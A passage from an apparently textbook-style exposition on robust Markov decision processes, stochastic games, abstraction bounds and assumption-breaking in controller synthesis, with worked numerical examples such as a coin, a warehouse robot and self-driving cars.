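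Rectangularity matters because the backward calculation takes a separate minimum in each state. In the coin example, the worst case is 0.4 after either heads or tails, so the calculation returns 0.4, as in the bottom row of the table, even if the analyst had a single coin in mind. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) ask when a fixed-point equation solves a robust MDP, and recall earlier proofs that either kind of rectangularity is enough.

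Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if nature can choose new probabilities at every step, after seeing the current state and the agent's action, the worst case is the same as for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the original set. Links between the probabilities for different state-action pairs then have no effect, because nature can choose again at each step. If the original set is already (s,a)-rectangular, the agent's best guaranteed reward is the same whether nature chooses once or at every visit, a result that Suilen and colleagues credit to Iyengar.

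The agent can learn probabilities that stay fixed. Suppose the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6 and never changes, and the agent calls a long series of tosses. The early tosses show which way the coin leans, and the agent can go on to win almost 60% of the calls. If nature picks a new bias before each call, past tosses don't help and the agent can guarantee only 50%. Grand-Clément analyses an example of this kind, where the best policy against fixed probabilities depends on the history, and the best policy against changing ones chooses each action with equal probability every time.

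The more realistic model is harder to solve. According to Suilen and colleagues, computing the worst case of a given policy takes polynomial time for convex sets of either rectangular kind, but is NP-hard in general when states are linked. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if nature chooses between only two candidate models. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), the values are less conservative without (s,a)-rectangularity, but the problems are harder.

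### Turning a robust MDP into a game

An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP becomes a turn-based stochastic game if we give nature its own state after each of the agent's actions. The agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution, and chance picks the next state. Nature may have infinitely many distributions to choose from, which an ordinary finite game doesn't allow. But if these distributions form a *polytope*, the set of all mixtures of finitely many corners, nature needs only the corners, because it can produce any other distribution by choosing a corner at random. For the coin, the corners are 0.4 and 0.6.

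*Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2023) proves that this translation preserves the best guaranteed average reward. The game takes two moves for each move of the robust MDP, so the translation doubles the agent's rewards and gives nature's moves a reward of 0. The game's size grows linearly with the size of the robust MDP and the number of corners. Earlier papers mentioned the connection informally, but Chatterjee and colleagues know of none that formalised it.

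The translation means that results on games also apply to robust MDPs. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given average reward is therefore in both NP and coNP, and strategy iteration works. Chatterjee and colleagues tested their version of strategy iteration on a grid where the agent may slip sideways and nature can change the probabilities by up to 0.2. It averaged 7.8 seconds over nine grid sizes. An earlier method based on value iteration averaged about 2,340 seconds on the eight sizes it finished and timed out on the largest. On another benchmark, a more specialised form of value iteration was faster than the new method, but it works only for models that settle into a single group of states and don't cycle with a fixed period.

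If an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.025 and 0.075, every corner has ten probabilities at their maximum and ten at their minimum, so there are 184,756 corners. With intervals like these, a solver can find nature's best choice without listing the corners. It gives every next state its minimum probability and then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the state that is worst for the agent and filling each state to its maximum before moving to the next. For example, suppose three next states have values 0, 0.5 and 1 and probabilities in [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.5]. The minimums add up to 0.5. Of the remaining 0.5, the worst state can take 0.4 and the middle one gets 0.1. The expected value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. Starting with the best state instead gives the most optimistic value, 0.7.

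The translation fails if probabilities in different states are linked, because a player in a stochastic game chooses separately in each state. We could let nature pick the coin's bias at the start and store it in the state, but Max must not see it, so this becomes the hard case from the section on information, where Max can't see the whole state. Chatterjee and colleagues leave linked sets open, along with sets with curved boundaries, which have infinitely many corners.

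Players in a stochastic game see each other's past moves, but the agent in a robust MDP sees only states and actions, not the probabilities that nature chose. Grand-Clément explains that this difference doesn't matter when memoryless strategies are optimal, as they are for discounted rewards with (s,a)-rectangular sets. For average rewards with s-rectangular sets, the corresponding game is concurrent, and its players may need to use the whole history. The theorem that these games have a value therefore doesn't directly apply when nature has to choose once and for all.

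### Unknown probabilities when there is also an opponent

When a two-player game also includes choices made by nature, the modeller must specify which player those choices favour. He and Parker distinguish *adversarial* uncertainty, which nature resolves against the players, from *controlled* uncertainty, which one or more players resolve in their own favour. In a zero-sum game, adversarial nature and Min can be treated as one player, which reduces the three-player game to an ordinary two-player game.

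When each player has their own objective, it is not obvious which player nature should favour. Letting one player resolve the uncertainty would treat what the analyst does not know as that player's decision, and letting both resolve it would require rules for how they coordinate. He and Parker therefore let nature minimise the sum of the two payoffs. They look for a *robust equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating, whatever the probabilities are. A robust equilibrium may not exist even if the game has an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities, since each choice may need a different equilibrium.

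Their algorithm first solves nature's problem for every pair of actions, using the greedy rule above. In a zero-sum game, it then solves a matrix game at each state. When the players have separate objectives, it must instead list the equilibria at each state and test each one by computing the most each player could gain by deviating, under the probabilities that favour the deviation. It discards an equilibrium if any player's gain is too large.

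He and Parker tested this by widening each transition probability in existing models into an interval, in most cases by 0.01 in each direction. For zero-sum games, they report that the running time stayed within a factor of two of the time with exact probabilities, though their results include a slight exception, a small model of a radio user and a jammer whose time rose from 1.39 to 2.94 seconds. The largest model of a protocol for sharing a radio channel ran faster with intervals because the iteration converged in fewer rounds. The slowdown varied far more in games with separate objectives. A two-robot model with about 20,000 states went from 8.55 to 2,896 seconds, while a model of devices sharing a channel went only from 578 to 614 seconds.

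In the jamming model, the user's guaranteed probability of success fell from 0.77 to 0.71 when each transition probability became uncertain by 0.01. Small errors in transition probabilities can accumulate over a run. Solving the game again with controlled uncertainty gives an upper value to compare with the adversarial one. The gap between the two values shows how much the result depends on the unknown probabilities.

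### Detail that an abstraction leaves out

An analyst can shrink a large model by merging many states into one *block*. The new model no longer records which state of the block the system is in, so something has to choose the state. In *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give this choice to one player and the choices of the original MDP to another.

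Suppose a block contains states u and v, and the agent wants to reach a goal. From u, action a succeeds with probability 0.9 and action b with probability 0.2. From v, action a succeeds with probability 0.3 and action b with probability 0.6. The true values are 0.9 at u and 0.6 at v. In the abstract game, the detail player picks u or v, and the agent then picks an action. If the detail player is hostile, the result is

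min( max(0.9, 0.2), max(0.3, 0.6) ) = 0.6,

and if it is helpful, the result is max(0.9, 0.6) = 0.9. Both true values lie between these bounds. An analyst who merged the two kinds of choice would have a single player with four options, worth 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Making that player hostile gives 0.2, which is a much weaker lower bound on what the agent can achieve.

The bounds also hold over n rounds of value iteration, by induction on n. Values in the original model and the abstract game both start from 0, so the lower bound holds at n = 0. Assume that after n rounds the hostile abstract value of each block is at most the true value of every state in it. In the next round, the hostile player takes the minimum over all the states in the block, including the true state, so the new abstract value is at most what the agent can get from the true state. The same argument with a maximum gives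 the upper bound.

The same abstract game also bounds the probability of success when the agent's choices are demonic. This probability is 0.2 at u and 0.3 at v, and the abstract game gives exactly the range from 0.2 to 0.3.

If the two bounds are far apart, the analyst can split a block and solve the game again. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) combines the abstraction with this kind of refinement. A natural block to split is one where the hostile and helpful detail players pick different states. In the example, separating u from v makes both bounds exact.

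The lower bound of 0.6 assumes that the agent can see whether it is in u or v before it acts. That is reasonable if the analyst dropped this detail only to save computing time, but wrong if the agent's sensors can't tell u from v. In that case the agent must act without knowing which state it is in. Action a then guarantees only 0.3 and action b only 0.2. By choosing a with probability 0.4 and b otherwise, the agent can guarantee 0.48, which is still below 0.6. The model therefore gives the hostile player too little power, because it lets the agent base its action on a detail that the real agent can't see.

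### Winning by breaking the assumption

Many guarantees hold only if the environment behaves reasonably. An engineer might write the specification as "if the environment behaves, then the system is safe". An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so an angelic system can satisfy this specification by making the environment misbehave.

Suppose a warehouse robot shares a hall with a worker, and the specification is "if the worker stays out of the marked lane, there is no collision". If the robot drives slowly, the worker stays out of the lane and the robot hits the worker with probability 0.01. The robot could also park a pallet in front of the only exit that avoids the lane. The worker then has to walk through the lane, and the probability of a collision is 0.5. Driving slowly meets the specification with probability 0.99, but blocking the exit meets it with probability 1 because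 the worker always breaks the assumption. A synthesis tool that maximises the probability of meeting the specification will therefore produce a strategy that blocks the exit.

Conditioning on the assumption doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hall is crowded half the time, and driving slowly leads to a collision with probability 0.02 when it is crowded and never when it is empty. A robot that blocks the exit only when the hall is crowded will never have a collision in the runs where the worker keeps to the assumption, so its probability of safety given the assumption is 1.

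We could also delete the worker's forbidden moves from the model, but then the worker has no legal move when the exit is blocked. Under the common rule that a player who can't move loses, the robot wins by trapping the worker.

Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications, have proposed several remedies. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli (2010) call a specification *well-separated* if the system can't force the environment to break its assumptions. One can test this by solving a second game in which the system tries to break the assumptions and the environment tries to keep them. In the warehouse, the robot wins this game with probability 1, so the specification fails the test.

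Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck (2019) instead forbid the controller from bringing about a situation from which the environment can no longer meet its assumptions. This rules out blocking the exit, so the best remaining choice is to drive slowly. However, the rule only stops the robot from making it impossible for the worker to stay out of the lane. The robot may still leave a gap beside the pallet so narrow that few workers will bother to squeeze through.

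Another remedy is to require the system to stay safe for as long as the environment has kept its assumptions so far. Suppose the robot hits the worker at noon and the worker crosses the lane at five o'clock. The implication holds because the assumption was false for the day as a whole, but the stricter specification counts the collision as a failure. This remedy doesn't help with the blocked exit, where the worker enters the lane before the collision.

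One can also require that the system's behavior worsen only gradually when an assumption fails. Roderick Bloem and colleagues (2009) proposed limiting the system's errors in proportion to the environment's errors. For the warehouse, one could prove a second bound without any assumption about the worker. With the exit blocked, this bound is no better than 0.5, so a designer who requires it to be small will reject that plan.

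### Is a hostile environment too pessimistic?

Critics of worst-case analysis object that its bounds are often useless. If other drivers may do anything their cars allow, one of them can ram a self-driving car at any time, and the guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision is 0. The bound is 0 for every design of the car's software, so it can't help an engineer choose between designs.

The usual reply is that a weaker opponent is itself an assumption, which needs its own evidence. Let A stand for "the other drivers behave normally". The probability of harm is at most

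P(harm while A holds) + P(A fails).

A proof can bound the first term, but bounding the second requires observation. Suppose the proof gives 0.001, and the other drivers behave normally on 300 independent test trips. As with the AI's 300 clean test runs, that only limits failures of A to about 1%, so the total bound is 0.011, nearly all of it from the assumption. Reducing the second term to 0.001 would take about 3,000 such trips. The car's own driving also affects how others drive, so if the developer changes the policy, the testers have to observe the drivers again.

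The charge of pessimism is weaker when the probabilities are unknown, because more data narrows nature's choices. About 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin give a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1, and 10,000 tosses narrow it to ±0.01. In the two-toss example, even a nature that sees the first toss could then move the answer only between 0.49 and 0.51. But in a model with 1,000 such intervals, about 50 would miss the true probability on average. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the analyst can make each one 99.995% reliable, but this widens them again.

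The analyst could get a tighter bound by treating the bias as fixed instead. That is an assumption too, and it fails if the coin wears down or someone can swap it. Tightening a loose bound that comes from an abstraction takes more computing time but no new assumption, because the analyst can split blocks until the bounds are close enough.

Other agents are the hard case, since neither more data nor a finer model makes an attacker less hostile. An analyst can still limit the number of violations, for example by letting the worker enter the lane at most once per shift, at the worst possible moment. The model's state then records how many violations are left, and the calculation is an ordinary game again. Calculating the guarantee for zero, one, two and more violations shows how quickly safety gets worse. The analyst can then see, before collecting evidence about the worker, how strong that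 evidence has to be.
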